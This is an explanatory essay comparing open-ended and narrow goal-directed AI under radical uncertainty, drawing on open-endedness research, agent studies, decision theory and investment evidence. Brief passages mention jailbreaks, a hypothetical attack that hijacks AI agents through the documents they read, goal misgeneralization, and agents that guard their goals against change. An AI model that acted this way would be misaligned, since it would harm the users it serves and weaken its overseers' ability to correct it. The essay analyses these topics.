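# Open-ended or narrow goal-directed AI: which kind changing environments, funding and procurement favour

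## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence systems differ in how many things they can do and where their aims come from. A chess program only plays chess, and its aim is always to win. A language model can draft a contract, fix a bug or plan a holiday, depending on what its user asks for. Researchers in a smaller field called open-endedness want systems that keep producing new things indefinitely, as biological evolution and science seem to do.

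The question is which AI systems people will keep building, copying and paying for as the world changes, open-ended ones or narrow goal-directed ones. Some researchers expect a fast-changing, unpredictable world to favour open-ended systems, because a system that pursues one narrow, fixed goal has no way to find a new skill if its existing one stops being useful. Others expect narrow or firmly goal-directed systems to do better because they cost less and buyers can check them more easily. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the phrase "open-ended versus narrow goal-directed", which combines four properties that vary separately.

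### Where the dispute began

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. One of its main claims was that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including a foolish one such as filling the universe with paperclips. Another was that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and protecting their goals from change.

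The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) replied in *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, that these arguments assume a particular picture of intelligence, in which an agent receives a reward signal and tries to maximise it. Goertzel granted that one could probably find a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that the behaviour of any given finite system maximises. He compared this to adding epicycles to save the Earth-centred model of the heavens. He wrote that people's goals shift constantly and have limited influence on what they do. As an alternative, he presented the theory that Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) proposed in *Open Ended Intelligence*, in which goals emerge from intelligent activity and keep changing with it. David Weinbaum told him that Bostrom was wrong to treat competence and goal as independent, because they "co-evolve and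 co-determine each other".

The same essay contains an early form of the selection argument. Goertzel suggested that in a struggle among powerful AI systems, the winners might be those free to build successors quite unlike themselves, while a system that had to preserve its utility function through every redesign would have fewer designs to choose from. He offered no model or data on whether fixed goals lose out in competition, and he did not think such a contest very likely. His argument also concerned superintelligent machines that write their own successors, so applying it to present-day AI, where companies choose between products and agencies choose between grant proposals, requires further argument.

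### Intelligence without a goal given in advance

Weinbaum and Veitas, who worked at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, start from a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. That definition assumes an agent with a clear boundary, an environment that exists independently of it, and a goal that makes some states of the world better than others. Weinbaum and Veitas object that something had to produce all three. In their view, general intelligence begins well before problem-solving, with the formation of the problems. They also argue that giving the agent a "universal" goal that covers every possible goal doesn't help, because whatever the agent does for some of those goals will damage others.

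Their alternative borrows the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea of individuation, the process through which a distinct thing comes to exist. Their running example is two people having an argument. The situation is unstable while the argument lasts, since one may persuade the other or they may fall out. Each point they settle becomes shared structure that shapes what they can say next, and the exchange continues because other points remain open. Nobody could have deduced the result from what the two believed at the start, because the interaction itself partly determines it.

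Weinbaum and Veitas then apply this to populations of interacting elements, which might be neurons, animals or people. By chance, some elements affect each other more than they affect the rest. If interactions become more likely once they have happened, as connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together, these elements form an increasingly stable cluster. The cluster acquires a boundary, and eventually the processes inside it sustain one another. It is then an individual, and can serve as an element in something larger. Values emerge late in this process, roughly as a market price emerges from many separate bargains, and once stable they characterise the individual that maintains them. Many individuals never become fully stable. They replace one part after another, so they look much the same from week to week but may end up unrecognisable. Weinbaum and Veitas think intelligence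 grows in this partly stable state.

They use "open-ended intelligence" to mean the whole process by which a population of dissimilar agents reaches higher and higher levels of coordination without a goal set in advance. Their main example is the evolution of life.

Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch a way to measure intelligence, but their formula for one part of it contradicts their description. They treat intelligence as an unspecified function of integration and operational complexity. Integration is $I(P)=\sum_i H(p_i)-H(P)$, where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a state. It is high when the members of population $P$ are strongly correlated. Operational complexity is supposed to reflect how many distinct behaviours the population can show. They write in the main text that completely unconnected agents have the highest operational complexity. But their formula for it adds up the average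 mutual information between one part of the population and the rest, which is zero for independent agents, so unconnected agents score lowest. They do list measurement among their unsolved problems.

A theory like this bears less directly on which AI systems win than the slogan suggests. It describes a process that runs through populations, and Weinbaum and Veitas call it complementary to goal-based intelligence. The individuals it produces can be superb at pursuing goals, as a hunting animal is. Weinbaum and Veitas also concede that nobody can foresee what the process will produce. This makes it hard to harness for a useful purpose, which is a drawback in a product.

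### Breadth, goal-directedness and fixed goals

Breadth is the easiest of the four properties to define. A narrow system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, and a general-purpose system performs well across many unrelated ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on a generality scale from G.0 to G.5. An agent at G.1 masters a single task, such as one game. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 covers several domains that draw on different abilities, and G.5 covers everything human minds do. They put AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2. They put ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with access to tools) at G.3.

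Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's other scales are autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change, and in how consequential a setting) and goal complexity. Goal complexity is different from breadth. They rate the Waymo car above ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity (GC.4 against GC.3) because it has to balance route, traffic law, safety and comfort, although it does far fewer kinds of tasks.

We can infer little about how strongly a system pursues a goal from how complicated the goal is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures this strength by building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to ascribe a goal to something when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The method is to pick a candidate utility function, work out how a system optimising it would probably act, and compare this with what the actual system does. The closer the match, the more goal-directed the system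 is with respect to that function. For example, a car that heads for the same address from every starting point and around every closed road scores high for the goal of reaching that address, while a car that turns at random matches no destination.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical faults in this approach and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The objection has force against a single overall score for how goal-directed a system is, because someone must first choose which goals to test. Most of the dispute about selection requires only a more modest comparison of two systems against the same candidate goal.

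A fixed goal is one that the system does not itself revise, whatever it learns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale for whether goals are fixed. They include this in goal complexity, where an agent at the top level, GC.5, can do everything the lower levels can and also generate its own goals without limit. This merges how difficult a goal is with who sets it, but at least one real system has set itself very simple programming goals. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small language model, Qwen3-4B, propose its own tasks or replace the ones a user gave it. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect squares.

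A claim about fixed goals has to specify which level of goal it means, because an agent can change its immediate goal while the instruction above it stays the same. Nachkov and colleagues point out that their agent's choices remain bounded by its design and by a standing instruction, which encouraged it to be curious. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes a similar case. Its agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, were told that they had no external task and could do what they wanted, but the same prompt described them as designed for continuous exploration.

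### What "open-ended" means exactly

The most exact definition of the fourth property comes from Google DeepMind. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on, such as papers from a laboratory, new organisms, or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer builds a statistical model from the first $t$ artifacts and uses it to predict a later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how far off the prediction was.

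The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at time $t$. However far ahead the observer then looks, something still further ahead will be harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that for any given future artifact, having seen more of the history makes the prediction better. A system is open-ended, for that observer, if both conditions hold.

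In a toy case with both novelty and learnability, the loss equals the gap, $T-t$. An observer who has seen 10 artifacts has a loss of 2 on the twelfth and 10 on the twentieth, and the loss keeps growing with distance, so the sequence is novel. It is also learnable, because after the observer sees five more artifacts, the loss on the twentieth drops to 5.

The conditions are too strict in one way, since every additional artifact has to improve the observer's predictions. Hughes and colleagues offer a looser version in which extra history only has to be unlikely to make the predictions worse. The conditions are lax in another way, since the loss must keep rising but need not rise without limit. A system whose loss grows by ever smaller amounts towards a ceiling would formally meet them.

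Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse learns nothing from the designs, a superintelligent alien finds them unsurprising, and a student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and instructive. Observers express what they care about by choosing a loss, which they must do before looking at the system. The judgment also depends on the time span. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve an expanding range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, stopped yielding much novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended with a horizon of one month. They add, admittedly loosely, that an open-ended system keeps its observer in radical uncertainty, in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes or put probabilities on them.

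In one everyday sense, "open-ended" also means that the system has no final target at which its work would be done. Four cases show how the definition applies.

An observer watching static on a television soon learns the statistics of the noise. After that, tomorrow's static is exactly as predictable as next year's, so the static fails the novelty condition. If someone switches the set at intervals to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each change is a surprise, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence fails the learnability condition. Hughes and colleagues designed the definition partly to exclude this kind of trivial unpredictability.

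A chess engine's goal is always to win, but whether the system is open-ended depends on what one counts as the artifacts. Many strong engines learned by playing against themselves, and Hughes and colleagues work through the parallel case of AlphaGo. Suppose the artifacts are the successive versions that emerge during training. Expert players find these versions' moves improbable yet winning, can improve by studying them, and then meet a later version that beats them again. The training run is therefore open-ended for those experts. It would not be for an oracle that already knew perfect play and so saw nothing new, or for an average club player, who would at some point stop learning from it. By contrast, a finished engine on sale plays from one fixed policy, so an observer with enough games to study would eventually stop being surprised by it.

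**Biological evolution** is the model for the whole field, and it comfortably meets the definition of open-endedness on any record we have. Someone who knew only the life of two billion years ago would be bad at predicting fish, worse at predicting birds, and almost entirely unable to predict parliaments. Yet each new form descends by small changes from earlier ones, so knowing the lineage helps with prediction. No finite record can prove the "for all $T$" in the formulas, so evolution is classed as open-ended because the pattern has held for a very long time.

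Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that models trained on a fixed body of data are not open-ended for anyone able to model that data, though they may seem open-ended to people, who can't remember as much as the training set contains. Hughes and colleagues allowed two exceptions. The first is that companies retrain models on new data. The second is that a model responds to whatever enters its context, so in principle it can recombine ideas without end if something outside it checks the results. A current language-model agent with memory, tools and others to interact with clearly falls within these exceptions, so deciding whether it is open-ended requires evidence.

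The largest body of evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents that people set up and steer. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months of Moltbook and followed 30,076 regularly active agents. They converted each text into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how far apart an agent's texts lay within a week. The average distance was 0.49 for an agent, compared with 0.79 for a human Reddit user's posts in a week and about 0.89 for two unrelated posts by different Reddit users. Over the agents' first four weeks, their average distance fell by about 0.013 a week. Some 65% of the agents with at least four weeks of data showed a downward trend, though for most of these it was too noisy to be statistically significant. Of all the agents, 12.7% ranked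 in the top fifth both for varied output and for differing from other agents.

These figures measure spread of meaning, which is related to novelty in the formal sense, but they don't directly measure learnability. The gap between agents and people is also much larger than the drift over time. Still, an agent whose output narrows as it ages is a poor candidate for open-endedness. The varied agents are exceptions, but some of their novelty may come from their owners. In interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, Lai and colleagues found that the owners of varied agents tended to prize originality and to give their agents broad or unusual material, changing it when the output went stale.

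*TerraLingua* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Its language-model agents live on a simulated grid, where they must find energy and die after a limited lifespan, but the texts they write remain. Later agents built on earlier ones' texts, producing branching lines of descent, shared norms and attempts at government. Besides novelty, the study measures whether a population keeps and elaborates its earlier inventions, which the persistent texts seem to have made possible. However, another language model did much of the interpreting, and a finite set of runs cannot show that the process would continue. The two results can both be true, since agents left to chat converge, while agents that face scarcity and have a lasting record build on earlier work, at least for a while.

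*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts essentially the definition above but, for brevity, also applies the term "open-ended AI" to systems partway along a continuum, such as language models with added memory. Many headline claims about open-ended AI concern this wider class.

### Six systems on four properties

The ordinary language-model agent of 2026 is broad, and it works on what people ask it to do. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the standard formal description. A person states a goal $g$ in words. At each step the agent chooses an action according to a policy $\pi(\cdot\mid H_t, g)$, which depends on the history so far, $H_t$, and on the goal. At the end it earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The goal $g$ has no time index, so the agent cannot change it within this set-up. The next user may state a different goal, but that change comes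 from the user.

Another system, POET, breeds simulated agents together with the terrains they must cross. It mutates the terrains as the agents improve and occasionally moves an agent from one terrain to another. Hughes and colleagues report that the resulting specialists can cross terrain that agents trained on it directly never learn to cross. They consider POET open-ended until its agents can handle every terrain it can generate.

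| System | Breadth | Goal-directed? | Does it revise its own goal? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, in training | One game | Yes, towards winning | No | Yes for human experts, short of perfect play |
| POET | One family of terrains | Yes, towards crossing them | No | Yes, until the terrains run out |
| Waymo car | Driving | Yes, towards safe arrival | No | No |
| Self-tasking Qwen3-4B agent | Varied small jobs with files and code | Yes, once it has picked a task | Picks its tasks, keeps its standing instruction | Barely, since tasks recur |
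| TerraLingua population | Untested outside its simulated world | Loosely, with no set objective | Yes, within the rules of that world | Partly, over finite runs |
| Frontier language-model agent, 2026 | General-purpose | Yes, towards the user's task | No | Little sign of it without human input |

The entries on the breadth of AlphaGo and the Waymo car follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and those on the open-endedness of AlphaGo and POET follow Hughes and colleagues. The other entries come from applying the definitions to what the studies above describe, and some are debatable, especially the TerraLingua row.

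AlphaGo and POET are the rows that least fit the usual contrast between open-ended and narrow goal-directed AI. Both are narrow and pursue a goal they cannot alter, yet both are open-ended for a good while. The frontier agent is nearly the opposite, with great breadth and a goal set by someone else. Evidence that general-purpose models beat specialised ones is therefore not evidence for open-endedness, and a success for open-ended search may also be a success for a fixed goal. Much of what people cite on either side of the dispute bears on only one of the four columns.

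### Selection pressure as applied to AI

Selection pressure is whatever makes some variants get copied, kept or funded more than others. In biology, selection requires that organisms vary, that offspring inherit their parents' traits, and that some organisms leave more offspring than others. Each of these conditions needs restating for AI, because hardly any AI system reproduces by itself.

Models differ in their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), in the method and data used to train them, in the instructions and tools that developers add, and in the aims that result from all of these. Several kinds of copying happen at once. Anyone who holds a file of weights can duplicate it perfectly at almost no cost. Rivals imitate a training method, with errors and improvements. A model's output can end up in the training data of later models. One of these lines of descent can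 end while another continues. For example, a company may delete a model but keep the method that produced it.

Selection can be done by the environment or by people. In *TerraLingua* the environment selects directly, because agents that fail to find energy die and others reproduce. Outside a simulation, the environment mostly acts through people's decisions. For example, new scams make a fraud detector trained on last year's scams less accurate, but it keeps running until somebody measures the loss and decides to replace it. Developers select when they choose which training run to continue, often by scores on fixed tests, which favour systems that do a specified task well. Buyers select when they renew or cancel. Funders commit money based on a proposal, before the system exists, and how much of their money open-endedness attracts is a separate question. Goertzel made part of this point when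 he objected to talk of minds drawn at random from all possible minds. He argued that the AI systems that come to exist will descend from ones that people chose to build, use and teach.

These selectors can favour different traits in the same system. On Moltbook, 69% of surveyed owners whose agents produced varied output named originality among the qualities they judged the agent by, against 39% of owners of less varied agents. Owners in the less varied group most often named accuracy and reliability. The survey is small and does not show whether owners' tastes shaped the agents or the reverse. One owner interviewed by Lai and colleagues wanted his agents to do things as similarly as possible each time, to avoid unpleasant surprises. His preference is ordinary for someone who relies on a tool, and it creates pressure against novelty, however fast the tool's environment is changing.

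The claim that a changing world favours open-ended AI is supported only if several conditions all hold. The world must change in ways that developers could not have prepared for. The change must hurt narrow or fixed-goal systems more than open-ended ones, and by enough to outweigh the extra cost of open-endedness. The people who choose between systems must notice this and act on it, rather than retrain the old system or buy a new narrow one. These conditions may also hold for one kind of thing and not another. For example, a laboratory could respond to an unpredictable world with an open-ended search for new methods, but sell only the obedient, single-purpose systems that the search produces.

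## Radical uncertainty and the limits of optimisation

Developers can prepare a system for a change they foresee by collecting examples of it or simulating it. The case for open-ended AI therefore depends on changes that nobody foresees. Economists have argued for a century about whether people can reason about such changes with probabilities, and AI researchers now argue about it too.

### Risk and radical uncertainty

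In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn down, but long records show roughly how many will, so it can treat the losses as a regular cost. A firm launching an unfamiliar product has no such records. Knight thought profit came from uncertainty, because competitors would all build a measurable risk into their prices.

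John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937. In his sense of the word, roulette was not uncertain and the weather was only moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or of a given copper price twenty years ahead.

Kay's article *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) is about the book of the same name that he wrote with Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. The article revives the distinction in other words, calling uncertainty resolvable if one can remove it by looking something up or describe it with a well-founded probability distribution, and radical otherwise.

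Some radical uncertainty concerns events that people can imagine. Before covid-19, Kay and King wrote that people must expect an epidemic caused by a virus that did not yet exist, but Kay sees no sense in asking how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. Other radical uncertainty concerns events that nobody has thought of. Nobody could discuss the chances of the wheel being invented before someone invented it. As Kay and King put it, "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." A city can stock masks for an epidemic without knowing how likely one is, but it can only prepare for an event that nobody has thought of by keeping some resources free.

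### Does every event have a probability?

Milton Friedman, a later Chicago economist, rejected Knight's distinction. He wrote that economists may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". He drew on work that Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy began between the wars, and that the statistician Leonard Savage developed into a full theory in 1954. All three inferred a person's probabilities from the bets that person would accept.

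Suppose someone would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells this person both tickets takes in £1.20 and pays out £1 whatever the weather. Economists use the term Dutch book for a set of bets that guarantees a loss. People willing to bet on everything can avoid one only if their bets fit a consistent set of probabilities. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions behaves as though maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities need not be based on any data.

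Kay replies that sensible people don't bet on most things. A stranger who offers them a bet probably knows more than they do, and declining it protects them from a Dutch book as well as consistent probabilities would. This reply is weaker for a system that has to act. A self-driving car that meets an object it doesn't recognise must brake, swerve or carry on, and each choice is in effect a bet.

Binmore (2017) raises a different objection in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A gambler who feels lucky may place perfectly consistent bets at roulette, but the probabilities those bets reveal may differ from the true ones.

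Binmore also points out that Savage himself called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside what he termed a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts his distinction: in a small world people can always look before they leap, while in a large world they have to cross some bridges when they come to them. Savage imagined a person arriving at the theory's probabilities by starting with snap judgments, working out what these would imply after every piece of information that might later arrive, and revising them until no contradictions remain. He set the limit because nobody can do this with information they cannot imagine. Binmore argues that someone who then meets a real surprise may reasonably rethink everything, whereas Savage's theory only lets them update their old probabilities.

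Binmore still considers Savage's theory as good a modelling tool as any other. He also regards any game as a small world, almost by definition. Success at Go is therefore weak evidence about how well an optimising system copes with a world whose possibilities nobody can list.

### Machine learning's closed world

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) applies Knight's distinction to AI. Two of its five authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had helped create POET, the system that breeds agents together with their terrains. The paper starts from the observation that billions of people keep producing new products, organisations, software and ideas, which change the conditions everyone else faces, so no developer can list all the situations a widely used system will meet.

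Machine learning, they argue, assumes this problem away. Their main target is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most versions treat the environment where the agent will work as identical to the one where it trained. They also have the agent maximise the expected value of

$$G=R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\dots$$

Here $R_1, R_2, \dots$ are the rewards at successive steps, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004, so a disaster that far away hardly affects what the agent learns.

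*Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) also describes traditional machine learning as based on a closed-world assumption. It surveys attempts to relax this assumption with systems that reject unfamiliar inputs, discover new categories and learn them without forgetting the old ones. Lehman and colleagues welcome work on recognising novelty but object that it leaves open how a system should respond.

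They then argue that optimising for anticipated risks can make a system more vulnerable to unanticipated ones. In one of their examples, an aeroplane carrying just enough fuel to reach its destination may do slightly better on a normal flight, but extra fuel gives the crew more options when something unexpected happens. If the designer's model leaves out the unexpected, it counts the extra fuel only as a cost, and an optimiser will remove it. Kay describes banks making a similar mistake before the financial crisis, when they returned "surplus" capital to shareholders. Using the same policy in many machines adds to the danger, since hundreds of self-driving cars that run it may all fail at once in rare weather.

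This part of the argument is a sound warning, but optimisation doesn't always remove safety margins. An optimiser removes a margin that worsens the result in its model and helps only in situations the model leaves out. A designer who distrusts the model can require a margin anyway.

Without special preparation, a neural network may not generalise well enough to cope with the unfamiliar. Lehman and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which an agent has learned to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their cap size and thickness. It then finds an unknown species that shares features with the familiar ones. The network will produce an answer, as it does for any input, but the sensible choice is to leave the mushroom alone because it is new and a mistake could be fatal. Friedman's "as if" probabilities have the same weakness, because one can always extract a number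 but nothing guarantees that it is any good.

The example counts against systems that ignore novelty, but an agent that maximises expected value can take novelty into account. If a meal has a value of 1 and death a value of −1,000, the agent should refuse any mushroom with more than about a 0.1% chance of being deadly, and few people would put the chance that low for an unknown species. The hard part is getting the system to recognise that the species is unknown. Lehman and colleagues doubt that current methods for estimating a network's uncertainty can always detect this, because small differences in the input may matter a lot. They add that the right response to novelty depends on the situation. A forager can walk away from a strange mushroom, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

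One possible response is meta-learning, or "learning how to learn", in which developers train an agent on many tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly. Lehman and colleagues argue that the usual set-up does not reward an ability to learn what the developers never thought to include. The training and test tasks come from the same fixed distribution, so after enough training the agent has met close variants of everything in it. Its best strategy on a new task is to take a few actions that reveal which familiar kind of task this is, and then run the solution it already has. This argument is about incentives, so it does not rule out that the ability appears anyway. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention that language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which can be seen as meta-learning that emerged from ordinary training.

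They call the standard approach "anticipate-and-train" and contrast it with "diversify-and-filter", which they find in evolution, markets and science. Evolution works without forecasts. It keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive, and later events eliminate the bets that fail. The organisms also create surprises for one another, and evolution can revise any part of them, including how they learn.

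Such a process can make a population robust by discarding many of the things it tries. That suits a laboratory running a hundred cheap experiments, but not a hospital that buys one system and needs it to work. Lehman and colleagues also present no experiment of their own. They know of no work that has applied open-endedness directly to unknown unknowns, and they say its successes in training agents have mostly been within a fixed class of environments.

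### Whether broad training already solves the problem

Large language models are the obvious counterexample. Their developers trained them with closed-world methods, yet the models handle a vast range of requests that nobody specifically prepared them for. Lehman and colleagues accept this, and suggest that much language-based behaviour is a form of interpolation between examples at a high level of abstraction, and that this may often be enough for ordinary business.

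Their evidence that something is still missing includes jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and agents whose small errors compound over long chains of steps. They concede that what models fail at keeps changing. Much of their evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier, which current ones far outperform. They already had to add "until recently" to their claim that language models failed at ARC, a set of puzzles meant to require skills with little support in the training data.

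In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) reply to one of Lehman and colleagues' more technical objections. The objection is that Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence arrives, need someone to define the space of possibilities first. But a language model gives some probability to every possible sequence of words, so its space already includes anything that words can describe. Unforeseen events become rare events or part of the "missing mass", the total probability of everything that has not yet turned up. Statisticians can estimate this mass. If five species appear only once in a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is roughly 5%.

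However, the birdwatcher's estimate assumes that the next sighting comes from the same wood as the first hundred, and the dispute is about what happens when the wood changes. Giving every sentence a probability also falls far short of understanding what each one would mean in practice. A model trained only on what people knew before the wheel would have given some tiny probability to a description of one, but it would have done the same for countless descriptions of useless objects, so those probabilities could not have been used to plan for wheels.

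Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do not expect larger models to remove the problem either. They argue that training text will always be scarce in some areas, such as know-how that is hard to put into words. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise lists scenarios absent from training as one source of uncertainty when a model is in use.

Broad training leaves fewer situations unforeseen, but only tests under changed conditions can show how much harm the remaining ones do. The success of broad training is evidence for breadth rather than open-endedness.

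Training may even discourage novelty. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to improve the language model. Lehman and colleagues suspect that a highly original solution might score badly because it would be unlike the answers the reward model was trained on. They propose testing this with answers that are correct but unusual. If they are right, developers are selecting against some of the novelty that is supposed to be useful in an unpredictable world.

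### A choice between two systems

Suppose a company must choose between a narrow system and a general-purpose one. The narrow system yields 10 if the market stays as expected and 0 if it changes, while the general-purpose system yields 6 and 5 respectively.

| | Narrow system | General-purpose system |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in the expected state | 10 | 6 |
| Payoff in the other state | 0 | 5 |
| Expected value, if the expected state has an 80% chance | 8 | 5.8 |
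| Worst payoff | 0 | 5 |
| Largest regret | 5 | 4 |

If the expected state has an 80% chance of occurring, the narrow system has the higher expected value, at $0.8\times10+0.2\times0=8$ compared with $0.8\times6+0.2\times5=5.8$ for the open-ended system. The narrow system stays ahead as long as that chance is above 5/9, or about 56%.

Two other rules need no probabilities. Maximin picks the option with the highest worst-case payoff, which is the general-purpose system. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a payoff and the best one available in the same state. The general-purpose system's largest regret is 4, if the market stays as expected, and the narrow system's is 5, if the market changes. Minimax regret therefore also favours the general-purpose system, but only just. If that system paid 4 instead of 6 in the expected state,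 its largest regret would be 6 and minimax regret would favour the narrow system, while maximin would still favour the general-purpose one.

A buyer may also know roughly how likely the expected state is, and even that can be enough to justify choosing the narrow system. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) is part of a line of work that represents such knowledge with generalisations of ordinary probability, such as a range. If the chance of the expected state is between 50% and 90%, the narrow system's expected value is between 5 and 9, and the general-purpose system's is between 5.5 and 5.9. A cautious buyer who compares the low ends will choose the general-purpose system. But if the range starts at 60%, the low ends are 6 and 5.6, and the same buyer will choose the narrow one.

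None of this requires a system to revise its goals. Making the worst payoff as high as possible is also an objective, and a goal-directed system can pursue it as persistently as any other. Researchers already train agents to minimise regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines agents that learn a stand-in for the goal their designers intended, such as heading for the corner of a maze because the prize was always there in training. It proves that this can happen when training approximately maximises expected value, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In simulated grid worlds, agents trained with existing regret-based methods also pursued the intended goal more reliably in unfamiliar surroundings than agents trained to maximise expected value, though these methods did not always find the ideal policy.

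Such caution does not make learning open-ended. In this kind of training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stall once the agent has reduced its largest regret as far as possible. The adversary then keeps choosing levels where no further reduction is possible, even if the agent could still improve on others. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning in cases where the standard method stopped.

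More seriously, none of these rules covers a state missing from the table. Suppose criminals find a new way to hijack AI systems through the documents they read. The general-purpose system has access to the company's email and accounts, so it loses 20, while the narrow system loses 1. A company that bought the general-purpose system as protection against the unknown would be worse off than if it had bought the narrow one. With this state added to the table, the narrow system has both the better worst-case payoff (−1 against −20) and the smaller maximum regret (5 against 19).

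Omitting just one option from the table can change which system minimax regret selects. Suppose the original table also included a reckless system with a payoff of 12 in the expected state and −10 in the other. The rule would not select this system, because its largest regret is 15. But adding it raises the best possible payoff in the expected state from 10 to 12, which increases the general-purpose system's largest regret from 4 to 6. The narrow system's largest regret stays at 5, so the rule now selects the narrow system.

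Lehman and colleagues make the same general criticism of training methods that take risk into account. The designer still has to supply the reward, the attitude to risk and the range of environments, so these methods protect against the unknown only as far as the designer can imagine it.

### Simple rules that beat optimisation

If a flawed model can mislead an optimiser, it may be better to optimise less. Kay, following the economist Herbert Simon, recommends looking for plans that are good enough and will survive surprises. Some of the best evidence for this comes from investment.

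In standard investment theory, investors estimate each asset's average return and how the assets' returns vary together, then calculate the mix with the best trade-off between return and risk. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared 14 such models with putting an equal share of the money in each asset. They used seven sets of monthly market data and judged each model on returns from periods not used for its estimates. No model was consistently better than equal shares in return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required. The version published in 2009, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, reports the same result.

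Optimisation can turn small errors in estimates into large mistakes in decisions. DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two assets that each return 8% a year, have the same volatility and move almost in step. The best mix is half of each. But if an investor estimates one return at 9%, the standard formula recommends putting 635% of the money in that asset and −535% in the other, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it. They also calculated that the basic optimising model would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50, whereas investors typically use 60 or 120 months.

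In their simulations, optimisation still beat equal shares when the data covered a long period, there were few assets, and the best mix was much better than equal shares. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat equal shares on every dataset and measure, but more strategies than before did on some. On a set of 24 stock portfolios, one optimising strategy earned more than twice as much return per unit of risk as equal shares. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the change to more volatile markets. If they are right, volatility helped the optimising strategies, which is a reason not to equate it with radical uncertainty.

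Flu forecasting is a case where the world did change abruptly. Google Flu Trends used search data to estimate the proportion of doctor visits that were flu-related. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a rule that uses the most recent week's figure as its forecast. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a co-author of the paper, gives the results in *Psychological AI*. From March 2007 to August 2015, which included the swine flu outbreak, the rule's average error was 9%, against 20% for Google's system. The rule did better in every year and against all three updates of Google's system. A better forecast was possible, since seasons and holidays also affect flu, but the rule adjusted within a week or so to anything unexpected.

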